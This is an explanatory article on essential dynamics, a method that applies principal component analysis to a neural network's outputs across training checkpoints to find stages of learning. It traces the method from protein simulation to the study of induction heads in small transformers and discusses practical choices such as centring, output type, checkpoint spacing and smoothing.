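# Essential dynamics: principal components of a neural network's outputs across training

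## Checkpoints, model outputs and principal components

Essential dynamics is a method for tracking how a neural network changes during training. Researchers save copies of the network at many points in training, run every copy on the same inputs, and record the outputs. They then use principal component analysis, a standard way of reducing data with thousands of dimensions to a few, to turn the outputs into a curve that can be plotted. The name comes from the study of protein motion. In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied the method to transformers, the type of network used in today's language models, and interpreted certain turning points of the curve as boundaries between stages of learning. Most of the evidence so far comes from very small transformers.

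A neural network is a long formula whose adjustable numbers are called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them over many thousands of small steps to lower the loss, a single number that measures how bad the network's predictions are on average. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one step. Even a toy language model has millions of weights, and nobody can see what it has learned by reading through them, which is the practical difficulty the method addresses.

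People usually watch the loss, which is easy to plot but leaves out a great deal. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) compares a language model's predictions on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after a short window early in training. The loss on "leys", the last piece of a repeated "The Dursleys", fell sharply. The loss on "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter" rose, because "Mrs" had come before "Dursley" both times until then. The model had become much better at repeating earlier text, which improved some predictions and worsened others, and the loss curve averages these effects together. This change was unusually large and left a visible bump in the curve. Olsson and colleagues point out that many interesting changes, such as the arrival of arithmetic, would be microscopic on it.

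### One checkpoint, one point

A researcher can keep the predictions separate instead of averaging them. This means running every checkpoint on the same set of probe inputs and recording the outputs in a fixed order. Each checkpoint's outputs are then the coordinates of a point, with one axis for each recorded output. Two outputs give a point on a plane, and three give a point in three-dimensional space. With more outputs, nobody can picture the space, but the arithmetic is the same.

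Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, used 512 probe sequences, and their network makes 16 predictions on each, one for every stretch of the sequence from its start. That comes to 8,192 contexts with a single number predicted for each, so one checkpoint is one point in 8,192 dimensions. The space that holds these points is called function space here. (Mathematicians use the term for something larger, the space of all functions on all possible inputs. The probe inputs pick out a finite piece of it.)

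Distance in this space has a plain meaning. For two checkpoints with outputs $f$ and $g$ on probe inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the squared distance is

$$\|f-g\|^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(f(x_i)-g(x_i)\big)^2 .$$

Two checkpoints lie close together when they produce nearly the same outputs on the probe inputs, however different their weights are. This is useful because many settings of the weights compute the same function. For instance, swapping two interchangeable parts of a layer reorders the weights without changing the outputs. But if a checkpoint's behaviour changes only on inputs outside the probe set, its point does not move. Carroll and colleagues found that their results hardly depended on the number of probe inputs once they had at least 16 sequences.

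Language models need one more step because they output many numbers for each text. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At every position, they output a score, called a logit, for how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. With a vocabulary of 5,000 and texts of 1,024 tokens, one text yields more than five million logits. Hoogland and colleagues therefore recorded one logit for each of 10,000 randomly chosen tokens, each from a different text and position.

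Using raw logits has a small drawback. Adding the same amount to all the logits at a position leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit can change, and move the point, even though the model's predictions stay the same.

### Principal components

Each of the few thousand checkpoints is now a point, and joining the points in training order gives a path. Nobody can visualize a path in 10,000 dimensions, so the next step is to choose a few directions to project it onto.

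A network's outputs at each checkpoint can be treated as a point in a high-dimensional space, and the points from successive checkpoints trace a curve. Principal component analysis projects this curve onto the few directions along which the points spread out most, which makes its bends easier to see than in a projection that bunches the points together.

Principal component analysis subtracts the average of all the points and finds the direction along which they vary most. That direction is the first principal component, or PC. The second is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. Each component is a list of coefficients, one for every recorded output, so it represents a pattern of outputs that rise and fall together. A checkpoint's coordinate along a component is its PC score, and the share of the total variance along a component is that component's explained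 variance.

In both of the small models described below, the first three components of Hoogland and colleagues' analysis explain about 78 per cent of the variance. That is a lot for three directions out of many thousands, but they still leave out more than a fifth of the variance, and a component's share of the variance doesn't measure its importance. A new ability that changes only a handful of the recorded outputs adds little variance, so it may end up in a component that nobody plots.

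Principal component analysis ignores the order of the checkpoints, so shuffling them gives the same components. The order is used only afterwards, to connect the points in a plot. A plot of two components can also place checkpoints close together when they are far apart along other components, so a crossing doesn't necessarily mean that the network returned to an earlier state. Looking at several pairs of components helps to reveal these differences.

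### Bigrams, in-context learning and induction heads

Judging whether the curve picks up real stages of learning requires networks in which some stages are already known. Language models have a few known stages that suit this test.

A bigram is a pair of neighbouring tokens. A model that has learned only bigram statistics predicts the next token from the current one alone. It might predict "York" after "New" as strongly in a recipe as in a travel guide.

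In-context learning is a model's ability to perform better by using material in its input, without changing its weights. Olsson and colleagues measure it as the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th, because a model that predicts late tokens better than early ones is using the text in between. In their models with more than one layer, the advantage of the later token grew from less than 0.15 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) to about 0.4 within one short window of training, and then stayed there. A gap of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the right token about one and a half times the probability at the later position.

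Much of this ability comes from induction heads. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions in a transformer to later ones, and an induction head is one that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the logit of the token that followed it. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the logit of "sat". Induction heads also explain both *Harry Potter* results, the gain on "leys" and the mistake over "Mrs Potter". An induction head depends on a second head in an earlier layer, which copies information about the preceding token into each position. An ordinary one-layer transformer therefore can't contain both heads, and Olsson and colleagues found that such models never develop much in-context learning.

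The share of in-context learning that induction heads explain depends on the size of the model. In small models made only of attention layers, Olsson and colleagues found that removing these heads removes almost all in-context learning. Their evidence for large models was mainly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tests larger models directly, using a synthetic prediction task. Silencing every induction head reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance. A model of 3 billion weights got much worse but stayed above chance, and silencing the same number of other heads did little harm. The formation of induction heads is therefore a well-supported landmark in the training of a two-layer model, and a method for finding stages of learning should detect it.

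A theoretical result also gives some support for looking at only a few directions. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the weights of a simplified transformer trained on a minimal task stay within a 19-dimensional subspace. In their experiments, three of those dimensions accounted for the emergence of the induction head. The result concerns the weights of a simplified network, so it does not carry over directly to the outputs of a model trained on real text.

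### The two recurring models

Two transformers from Hoogland and colleagues' paper come up again and again in this subject.

| | Language model | Regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 3,355,016 | 51,717 |
| Structure | 2 layers, 8 attention heads each, attention only | 2 layers, 4 attention heads each, with ordinary feed-forward parts |
| Training data | About 5 billion tokens of text, 5,000-token vocabulary | Synthetic regression problems, new ones at every step |
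| Training steps | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Checkpoints | 5,000 saved, though most analyses use every tenth | 5,000, evenly spaced |
| Numbers recorded per checkpoint | 10,000 | 81,920 |
| Explained variance of PCs 1, 2 and 3 | 56%, 15%, 7% | 65%, 8%, 5% |

The language model is about the simplest that can form induction heads. Training used text from the Pile, a large public collection, and took around six hours on a single GPU.

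The regression model is trained on sequences that each have a hidden rule, a list $\mathbf{t}$ of four random numbers. The network receives an input $x_1$, also four random numbers, then the answer $y_1 = \mathbf{t} \cdot x_1$ plus a little noise, then another such pair, and so on for up to eight inputs. It has to predict each answer before receiving it. Since every sequence has a new rule, the network can do well only by working out the rule from the earlier pairs in the sequence. This makes the task a clean case of in-context learning, and statisticians know the best possible predictions for it. The counterpart to bigrams is always answering zero, the average over all rules, which is the best a network can do if it ignores the earlier pairs. This network learns to do roughly that in its first thousand steps or so.

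The 81,920 numbers come from 1,024 probe sequences with 80 outputs each. Only eight of the 80 outputs are predictions that training scored, and the other 72 are by-products of how the network formats its output. Nine-tenths of the coordinates in this function space therefore describe outputs that the loss did not act on directly, which makes it harder to read the regression model's curve as a record of its predictions. Carroll and colleagues, working with a larger regression transformer of 2.65 million weights, kept only the predictions.

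### Finding stages without knowing what they are

The regression model also changed in ways that its loss curve barely shows. Its test loss fell by 2.21 between steps 1,000 and 40,000, as it learned to use the context, but by only about 0.12 over the next 280,000 steps. During those later steps, the model improved on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, and many of the weights in its normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through the network, shrank to zero.

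Researchers can detect changes like these with measurements designed for them. To test for bigrams, for example, Hoogland and colleagues compared the language model's predictions with the frequencies of token pairs in its training text, and found that by about step 900 the model had come within 0.3 nats of the best possible match. But a researcher has to have bigrams in mind to design that test, so no such test is available when a network is learning something nobody has thought of.

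Essential dynamics promises a way round this. It needs only the checkpoints' outputs, not a theory of what the network is learning, so a sharp turn in the curve can direct attention to a particular step before anyone has a guess about what happened there. The components may not help much in finding out what happened, since Hoogland and colleagues warn that they need not be interpretable. In their experiments, they took the stage boundaries from another quantity, the local learning coefficient, which measures how degenerate the loss is around a given set of weights, and used the curve as a check. The later version of the paper, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024), also promises discovery without prior knowledge, but bases this on the learning coefficient and leaves the projected curve out of the main text.

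## Origins in protein simulation and the move to neural networks

Essential dynamics began as a way to analyze simulations of proteins. A protein is a folded chain of amino acids that often has to change shape to function, for instance by opening a cleft to let another molecule in. Chemists study these movements with molecular dynamics, which simulates a protein by calculating the forces on every atom and moving the atoms forward in tiny time steps. The output shows a thousand or more atoms all jiggling at once, which makes the important changes in shape hard to pick out.

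*Essential Dynamics of Proteins* (Amadei, Linssen and Berendsen, 1993) analysed two simulations of lysozyme, a 129-amino-acid enzyme from hen egg white. One followed the protein in a vacuum for 1,000 picoseconds (a billionth of a second). The other followed it among 5,345 water molecules for 900 picoseconds and stored the atoms' positions 20 times per picosecond, giving about 18,000 frames.

### From a film of atoms to a few directions

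A simulated protein drifts and tumbles as well as changing shape, and the tumbling would swamp everything else. Amadei and colleagues therefore moved and rotated every frame until it fitted the first frame as closely as possible. For this fit they used the alpha carbons, one backbone atom from each amino acid. Each frame then became a list $x$ of coordinates, three per atom, from which they computed the covariance matrix

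$$C = \big\langle (x-\langle x\rangle)(x-\langle x\rangle)^{\mathsf T} \big\rangle .$$

The angle brackets denote an average over all frames, so each entry of $C$ measures how much two coordinates tend to vary together around their averages. Diagonalising $C$ gives a set of perpendicular eigenvectors, which are the principal components. Each eigenvalue is the protein's mean squared displacement along its eigenvector, which is the variance of that component.

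For the protein in water, 20 of the 387 directions available to the alpha carbons accounted for 90 per cent of the motion. With every atom included, 35 directions out of 3,792 did the same. (Diagonalising the larger matrix took 20.4 hours on a computer of the time. The smaller one took 24 seconds.)

The share of motion was only half of the argument. Along most directions the protein stayed close to its average position, and its displacements followed a narrow bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, as they would if a stiff spring held it in place. Every direction with a clearly different distribution was among the first ten. Amadei and colleagues called the space of the few large directions the essential subspace. If $\xi$ stands for the coordinates inside it and $s_i$ for the remaining ones, the protein's potential energy is roughly

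$$V(\xi, s) \approx V(\xi, 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i k_i s_i^2 ,$$

where $k_i$ is the stiffness of spring $i$. Stiff springs keep every $s_i$ near zero, so a simulation could fix them all at zero and calculate only the motion in $\xi$. Cheaper simulation was one of the main hopes, and "essential" had a specific meaning in that context: the equations of motion could do without the other directions.

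In the water simulation, the leading directions also made biological sense. Movement along the first eigenvector flexed the entrance to the cleft where lysozyme's reaction takes place, while the two amino acids that carry it out stayed rigid. In the vacuum simulation the flexing disappeared, and most of the large motion came from one end of the chain. So a direction can have a large variance but little to do with the protein's function.

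Amadei and colleagues also plotted the trajectory on pairs of eigenvectors, as people now do for neural networks. The trajectory filled a smaller region on the first and second eigenvectors than two independent motions would have, but it filled nearly the whole range on the 20th and 50th. Principal component analysis only guarantees that the scores along two components have no linear correlation. The scores can still depend on each other nonlinearly, which is why the plots can have interesting shapes.

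Little of the mathematics was new. *A Retrospective on the Development of Methods* (Hayward, 2023) traces its use on proteins to Karplus and Kushick, who used a mass-weighted version to estimate entropy in 1981. Several other groups reported similar findings in the early 1990s. Hayward thinks the 1993 paper had more impact partly because words like "essential" conveyed how small the important subspace was. Protein researchers still use the method routinely. *All-Atom Simulations Reveal the Effect of Membrane Composition on the Signaling of the NKG2A/CD94/HLA-E Immune Receptor Complex* (2024), for example, follows much the same steps, from alignment to projection.

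### The dispute over short simulations

A nanosecond is short for a protein, so a second simulation might give different components. In *Principal component analysis and long time protein dynamics*, Balsera, Wriggers and colleagues (1996) argued that simulations of limited length contain too much sampling error to identify a protein's slow motions. They supported this with simulations of G-actin, a protein from the cell's skeleton, and with a mathematical model that principal component analysis should recover exactly. According to Hayward's description of the G-actin test, they split a 470-picosecond simulation in half, analysed each half separately and found that the leading subspaces were not consistent between the two halves.

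A related measure of agreement takes the first $M$ components from each half, as unit vectors $a_i$ and $b_j$, and computes

$$O = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} (a_i \cdot b_j)^2}\, .$$

This equals 1 when the two sets span the same subspace and 0 when the subspaces are at right angles. It can equal 1 even if no single component in one set matches any in the other. de Groot (1996) found that individual components had not fully settled after a few hundred picoseconds, although the subspace containing them was reproducible. This happens easily when two components have similar variances. For example, if a cloud of points is almost circular, moving a few points can rotate its longest axis by a large angle while the plane of the cloud stays the same.

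Later evidence supported the method. Hayward cites 2-nanosecond simulations of two other proteins that gave stable subspaces, and much more recent work that confirmed this over tens of nanoseconds. These results address the worry about reproducibility better than they address Balsera and colleagues' point about slow motions, because a movement that takes a microsecond won't show up in any of these simulations, however well they agree.

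The difference between a stable subspace and stable components matters for neural networks. In the small regression transformer, the second and third components explain fairly similar shares of the variance, 8 and 5 per cent. If they mixed in a second analysis, the three-dimensional curve would keep its shape, but the two-dimensional plots of one component against another, where people look for turning points, would change.

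### Neurons, then tokens

Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they record many neurons at once. In *Optical Imaging of Neuronal Populations During Decision-Making* (2005), Briggman, Abarbanel and Kristan repeatedly gave the leech nervous system the same stimulus, which sometimes led to swimming and sometimes to crawling. With principal component analysis and a second statistical method, they found groups of neurons whose joint activity distinguished the two outcomes earlier than any single neuron did. A decision is more like training than a protein's vibration is, because it has a beginning and an end. The experimenters could also repeat it. Hoogland and colleagues later drew on neuroscience for some of their geometry, citing a 2018 thesis by Jimenez Rodriguez on the shapes of neural activity trajectories in the basal ganglia, a part of the brain involved in starting movements.

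The first application to transformers had a separate origin. Olsson and colleagues credit the core idea to Erhan and colleagues' 2010 work on how networks learn, and they do not cite the protein literature. They also recorded losses instead of outputs. They picked one position in each of 10,000 random 512-token passages and recorded every checkpoint's loss on that token, which gave a list of 10,000 losses per checkpoint. They stacked the lists from all the models in a family into one matrix and projected it onto its first two principal components, so that every model in the family appeared on the same axes.

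| | Small models | Full-scale models |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 12 | 6 |
| Layers | 1 to 6 | 4 to 40 |
| Weights, not counting embeddings | Not listed | 13 million to 13 billion |
| Checkpoints per model | 200 | 14 or 15 |
| Spacing of checkpoints | Every 50 steps, or about 50 million tokens | Doubling from one to the next |
| Window in which induction heads form | About 1 to 3 billion tokens | About 2.5 to 5 billion tokens |

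The curves pivoted abruptly inside the window where in-context learning improved and induction heads formed, except in the one-layer models, which cannot form ordinary induction heads. Olsson and colleagues had marked the window from the rate at which in-context learning improved, so they did not choose it to fit the pivot. They concluded that whatever happens in the window is the main departure from the basic path their transformers follow.

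Two further experiments give stronger evidence than timing alone that the window is linked to induction heads. The first altered the attention heads so that a single layer could do the job of an induction head. One-layer models with this change did acquire in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual. This makes it harder to attribute the one-layer exception to an unrelated weakness of shallow networks.

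In the second experiment, Olsson and colleagues worked in the space of losses itself. They subtracted a small model's 10,000 losses at the start of the window from those at the end to get the direction in which the model had moved. They then removed attention heads one at a time and measured how the losses changed. Removing an induction head moved the model backwards along that direction. This links the direction to a known mechanism, which a bend in a plot cannot do by itself.

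The evidence from large models is much sparser. The small models have about 40 checkpoints inside their window. The four smallest full-scale models have consecutive checkpoints at 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one falls between 2.5 and 5 billion. Any change of direction will look abrupt at that spacing. Olsson and colleagues say that coinciding events are weaker evidence when the record has 15 points. Models trained on the same dataset also saw the same text in the same order, so they are less independent than their number suggests, though small models trained only on books changed in the same way.

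Bends can also come from the training schedule. In the small models, Olsson and colleagues reduced weight decay, a setting that continually shrinks the weights, at about 5 billion tokens. The loss curves deviated slightly, and one of their measurements of attention heads bent visibly. The reduction came well after the window, so it doesn't explain the pivot, but it is a reason to check the schedule before looking for a new ability when a turning point appears at an unfamiliar step.

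### From losses to outputs

The two lines of work met in February 2024, when Hoogland and colleagues took the name essential dynamics from molecular dynamics and credited Olsson and colleagues with starting this kind of analysis in transformers. Carroll and colleagues use the name trajectory PCA as a synonym. Hoogland and colleagues interpreted the earlier pivot as a smooth bend that looked sharp only because there were too few checkpoints. They also cited the pivot's appearance in models of up to 13 billion weights as a sign that the method would scale, which is optimistic given how few checkpoints those models had.

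Their main change was to record outputs instead of losses. A turning point in a curve drawn from one is not necessarily a turning point in a curve drawn from the other. Suppose the right answer to a regression problem is 1 and a network's prediction moves steadily from 0 to 2. The output moves in a straight line, but the squared error falls from 1 to 0 and then climbs back to 1, so the loss curve turns round halfway. The loss also doesn't show the direction of a mistake, since predictions of 0 and 2 score the same. Outputs distinguish the two, and they can be recorded without knowing the right answers.

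Losses do have one advantage over raw logits for language models, because adding the same constant to every logit at a position changes the logits but not the loss.

### A protein near equilibrium and a network in training

The calculation is the same for neural networks as for proteins, except that the outputs need no alignment. A protein drifts and tumbles during a simulation, and its coordinates mean little until that motion is removed. Each network output already refers to the same prediction on the same input at every checkpoint. The closest equivalent to a protein's drift is a shift shared by all of a language model's logits at a position. Subtracting the average logit at each position would remove it.

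The neural network studies had less data relative to the number of variables than the protein simulation did. Amadei and colleagues note that a set of $S$ frames can give at most $S-1$ components with any variance. Their simulation in water had about 18,000 frames for at most 3,792 coordinates. Hoogland and colleagues had half as many checkpoints as recorded outputs for their language model. Olsson and colleagues had fewer than 90 checkpoints in total from their full-scale models, with 10,000 losses for each checkpoint, so their analysis could find fewer than 90 components.

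A bigger difference is that Amadei and colleagues assumed a protein in equilibrium. Such a protein keeps returning to the same shapes, so each frame is a sample from one fixed distribution and the order of the frames hardly matters. Hayward points out that researchers even apply the method to collections of crystal structures, which have no order in time. When a protein is in equilibrium, clusters in a plot of the first two components may correspond to its stable shapes.

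Training starts from random weights and does not normally return to them. A cluster of checkpoints may only show that the network was changing slowly or was saved often. The components also depend on the saving schedule, because evenly spaced checkpoints give most of the weight to late training, while intervals that double each time give much more to the beginning. By contrast, saving an equilibrium simulation half as often would leave its components about the same if it ran long enough.

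The test that Balsera and colleagues used does not work for neural network training either. A network may learn bigrams in the first half of training and form induction heads in the second, so the two halves should disagree even if the method works perfectly. The natural substitute is to train the network again from a different random start.

The protein argument for ignoring the small components also doesn't carry over to networks. In lysozyme, those directions behaved like stiff springs, which suggested they held nothing of interest. A network that moves steadily along some direction during training produces a roughly flat distribution of scores whether the change is important or trivial, so the same Gaussian test would do little to tell the two apart. The variance outside the first three components of the two small transformers could therefore include real learning.

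Amadei and colleagues set limits that exclude something like training. They expected a major change of shape to alter the essential subspace, and unfolding to increase its dimension. A training run more closely resembles a protein simulation that stopped too early. Even in the 900-picosecond simulation of lysozyme in water, some motions among the first ten directions had not yet settled into a steady range. Simulations that stop too early can produce cosine-shaped components from random diffusion alone. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, found that the variances of network weights over training resemble those of a random walk with drift. A protein researcher who suspects this problem can run the simulation for longer, but a longer training run only adds new events at the end.

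Hoogland and colleagues took the name from work on proteins, but their main analogy is with the development of a cell. No two cells are exactly alike, yet cells of the same type pass through the same recognisable stages on the way to their final form. Development is a much better comparison for training than an equilibrium is, because development and training both run in one direction. But biologists can recognise the stages because they watch many cells develop, so meeting the same standard of evidence would require many training runs. Hoogland and colleagues had five runs of their regression model and one of their language model.

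## From checkpoints to a projected curve

The calculation behind essential dynamics takes only a few lines of code. Most of the judgement goes into choices such as which outputs to record, when to save checkpoints and how heavily to smooth the result. Only some of these choices change the curve's shape much.

### The calculation

Suppose a researcher has $T$ checkpoints and a fixed set of probe inputs on which each checkpoint produces $N$ numbers. The numbers from one checkpoint form a row. Stacking the rows in training order gives a data matrix $F$ with $T$ rows and $N$ columns, so each column is the history of one output over the whole of training. For Hoogland and colleagues' regression model, the matrix has 5,000 rows and 81,920 columns. The next step is to centre it by subtracting each column's average:

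$$X_{tj} = F_{tj} - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{s=1}^{T} F_{sj} .$$

A standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition, then splits the centred matrix into three parts:

$$X = U \Lambda V^{\mathsf T} .$$

The columns of $V$ are the principal components, and their entries are called loadings. The diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ contains the singular values $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$, which measure how far the checkpoints spread out along each component. Component $i$ explains a share $\lambda_i^2 / \sum_k \lambda_k^2$ of the variance. The columns of $U$ give the time courses, and the score of checkpoint $t$ on component $i$ is

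$$y_i(t) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} X_{tj} V_{ji} = \lambda_i U_{ti} .$$

Keeping only the first few columns of $V$ reduces each checkpoint from thousands of numbers to two, three or four. The decomposition does not determine the sign of each component, so two programs can draw mirror images of the same curve, and "up" or "down" in a plot has no meaning by itself.

Any other list of outputs on the same probe inputs can be added to the same plot by subtracting the same averages and multiplying by the same $V$. Carroll and colleagues marked two theoretically ideal regression methods on their plots this way. They left both methods out of the decomposition, so neither could influence the components.

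The scores can be computed from the matrix $XX^{\mathsf T}$, whose eigenvectors are the columns of $U$. This matrix has 25 million entries. The covariance matrix of the outputs, which textbooks usually use, gives the same scores but has 6.7 billion entries, because there are 81,920 outputs. Each entry of $XX^{\mathsf T}$ is the inner product of two rows of $X$, one for each of two checkpoints, and these inner products determine the shape of the curve.

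The scores are usually a little noisy, so the last step before plotting is to smooth them. A Gaussian kernel replaces each score with a weighted average of its neighbours:

$$\tilde y_i(t) = \frac{\sum_{s} e^{-(t-s)^2/2\sigma^2}\, y_i(s)}{\sum_{s} e^{-(t-s)^2/2\sigma^2}} .$$

Here $t$ and $s$ index checkpoints, and the width $\sigma$ sets how far the averaging reaches. The smoothed scores form the developmental trajectory. Researchers plot it for every pair of components, giving three plots for three components and six for four. They also plot each score against training time, which shows when a bend happened and how long it took.

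### Three checkpoints and two inputs

A small example shows what the components capture. A model has one output for input A and one for input B, each 0 when the model has learned nothing and 1 when it has learned the right answer. It learns A completely and then learns B.

| Checkpoint | Output on A | Output on B | PC1 score | PC2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.71 | −0.24 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
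| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.24 |

The average outputs are 2/3 on A and 1/3 on B. Subtracting them gives

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} -\tfrac23 & -\tfrac13 \\ \tfrac13 & -\tfrac13 \\ \tfrac13 & \tfrac23 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X^{\mathsf T}X = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac23 & \tfrac13 \\ \tfrac13 & \tfrac23 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The eigenvalues of $X^{\mathsf T}X$ are 1 and 1/3, the squares of the singular values of $X$, so the components explain 75 and 25 per cent of the variance. Their directions are $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$.

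PC1 adds the two outputs and measures overall progress. PC2 subtracts one from the other and measures how far A is ahead of B, so neither component corresponds to a single skill. PC2 rises while the model learns A, peaks exactly when A is complete, and falls while the model learns B. PC1 explains three times as much variance as PC2, although the two skills are equally large.

The turn happens when the model finishes learning A only because it starts learning B at that moment. When the two periods of learning overlap, the difference between the outputs peaks when both are growing at the same rate. If both outputs follow the same symmetrical S-shaped curve, with B some time behind A, the peak comes halfway between the time the model has half learned A and the time it has half learned B. A turn in a component like this marks a shift in what the model is mostly learning, which may come well before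 or after the model finishes learning a skill.

### Subtracting the average

Without centring, the result depends on where zero happens to be. If we add 10 to every output in the example, the checkpoints become (10, 10), (11, 10) and (11, 11). The model still learns the same thing, and with centring the scores stay the same. Without centring, the leading component takes up 99.95 per cent of the total, because it mainly measures how far the outputs are from zero. The rise and fall that PC2 recorded is still there, but it now makes up only 0.05 per cent and would be easy to dismiss as noise.

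Carroll and colleagues state that they centre their matrix, meaning that they subtract the averages. Hoogland and colleagues don't mention this step. They write their matrix as $A$, with one column per checkpoint, and call $AA^{\mathsf T}$ its covariance matrix, which is correct only if $A$ has been centred. Most software for principal component analysis centres the data automatically, so they probably did centre it and just left the step out of their notation.

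Centring also puts the origin of every plot at the average of the saved checkpoints. In the example, this is the point (2/3, 1/3), which the model never reaches. It is not significant in itself that a curve passes near the origin or circles it.

### Logits, probabilities or losses

A language model's prediction can go into the matrix as a logit, a probability or a loss, and the three respond to different changes. The table below shows this for a vocabulary of two tokens. The left column gives the correct token's logit minus the other token's.

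| Lead of the correct token | Its probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.00005 | 10.0 |
| −5 | 0.007 | 5.0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |

When the lead grows from 0 to 5 and then from 5 to 10, the model moves the same distance in logits each time. Its probability hardly changes in the second step, because it was already almost certain. Logits therefore keep changing as the model grows more confident on tokens it already predicts well, while probabilities change most where the model is undecided. Losses flatten out when the model is right but keep growing when it is confidently wrong, so a few bad mistakes can have a large effect.

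Hoogland and colleagues use logits and do not compare them with the alternatives. The choice could matter later in their curve, where a change in direction might come from new predictions or from rising confidence in old ones.

### Which inputs, and how many

A modest number of probe inputs is often enough to estimate the curve. Each entry of $XX^{\mathsf T}$ is a sum over the recorded outputs, so dividing it by $N$ gives an average over the probe inputs. A random sample estimates such an average fairly well, with an error proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$. The curve stabilizes once these averages do.

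Carroll and colleagues tested this with nested sets of 1, 4, 16 and 128 sequences. They plotted the leading four scores over time for each set and compared the curves with those from their usual 512 sequences. With 16 sequences, which give 256 predictions per checkpoint instead of 8,192, the curves already looked "somewhat" like those from 512, and they stayed fairly stable as the sets grew. They compared the curves by eye, though, and every sequence had the same hidden rule. Ordinary text varies much more, so 16 passages would probably be too few for a language model.

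Adding more inputs of the same kind does not make a rare skill easier to see. If a skill affects one token in a thousand, a random sample of 10,000 tokens will contain about ten examples. A sample of a million will contain about a thousand, but they will contribute about the same share of the variance. To make the skill visible, researchers must choose inputs that call for it, so they need some idea of what to look for.

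Carroll and colleagues' results show how much the selection can matter. For every component, they averaged the absolute size of the loadings at each of the 16 positions in a sequence:

$$A_{i,k} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \left| V_{(b-1)K+k,\; i} \right| ,$$

where $B$ is the number of sequences, $K$ is 16, and $k$ is the position of the prediction. Predictions 3, 4 and 5 contributed most to PC2, predictions 1 and 2 contributed strongly to PC3, and later predictions dominated PC4.

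This pattern arises because the hidden rule in their task has eight unknown numbers. When a network has seen only a few examples, its predictions depend on prior assumptions about what rules look like, but once there are plenty of examples, many different methods give nearly the same answer. Recording only the sixteenth prediction would have missed most of the behaviour that PC2 captured. Carroll and colleagues describe the use of all 16 predictions as an important design choice.

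They drew all their probe sequences from one rule that every model had been trained on, so that they could compare the models on familiar inputs. They point out that the same technique could be used with unfamiliar inputs to study how models behave outside their training data. This could have been useful for the smaller regression model, which got worse on unusually large inputs late in training. Typical sequences contain very few such inputs, so this change could hardly affect the curve.

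### Linear or logarithmic spacing

In the small example, the saving schedule strongly affects the components even when the model learns the same things. Suppose the model stays at (1, 1) after learning B, and the researcher saves that final state eight times. The explained variances change from 75 and 25 per cent to about 85 and 15. PC1, which weighted the two outputs equally, now has loadings of 0.55 on A and 0.84 on B. The PC2 scores become −0.32, 0.52 and −0.03. The turn is still at the second checkpoint, but the fall after it is now smaller than the rise before it.

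Carroll and colleagues checked the effect on real training runs of 150,000 steps each. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and added a logarithmic series, in which each step number is about 1.2 per cent larger than the one before. The two series together gave 2,203 checkpoints. About 40 per cent of the distinct checkpoints in the logarithmic series come from the first 1,000 steps, compared with less than 1 per cent in the linear series.

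They ran the analysis on each series separately and on both together. The combined curves resembled the logarithmic ones, while the linear curves were "different enough" that they suspected other kinds of variation dominated. They used a much narrower smoothing kernel for the linear series, with a width of 3 instead of 20, so some of the visible difference may come from the smoothing. The smoothing doesn't affect the components, which are computed first. This test gives more reason for caution than the one on the number of inputs, because two reasonable saving schedules produced noticeably different curves from the same training runs.

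Neither logarithmic nor even spacing of checkpoints is right in general. Logarithmic spacing captures the rapid changes at the start of training but leaves wide gaps later, where a smooth bend can look like a sharp point. Hoogland and colleagues used even spacing for both of their models. For the regression model, they used one checkpoint every 100 steps, so only about ten of the 5,000 checkpoints come from the first 1,000 steps, when the network learned to answer roughly zero. Those ten have very little effect on the components.

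A researcher could separate the schedule's two roles by saving checkpoints densely wherever change is fast, then weighting each one by the length of training it covers. Reweighting the same checkpoints based on the logarithm of time would show directly which features of the curve appear under both weightings.

### Smoothing width

Smoothing rounds off corners. If a score rises in a straight line and then falls at the same rate, the kernel lowers its peak by about $0.8\sigma$ times the slope but doesn't change when the peak occurs. If one side is steeper, the peak moves towards the gentler side. For a score that rises three times as fast as it falls, the smoothed peak comes about $0.67\sigma$ too late.

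Hoogland and colleagues increased the kernel width over training. For the language model, it grew from 50 at the start to 160 at step 30,000. For the regression model, it grew from 15 in the opening stage to 60 about halfway through the next one. They do not give the unit, but it is probably one checkpoint, since a kernel 15 steps wide would have no effect on checkpoints that are 100 steps apart. If so, the regression model's narrowest kernel was 1,500 steps wide, longer than the opening stage of about 1,000 steps, and the lopsided peak described above would come about 1,000 steps late. This delay hardly matters for a bend at step 100,000, but it makes the exact timing of anything in the first few thousand steps doubtful. The problem is smaller for the language model, whose initial kernel was 500 steps wide if the analysis used all 5,000 of its checkpoints.

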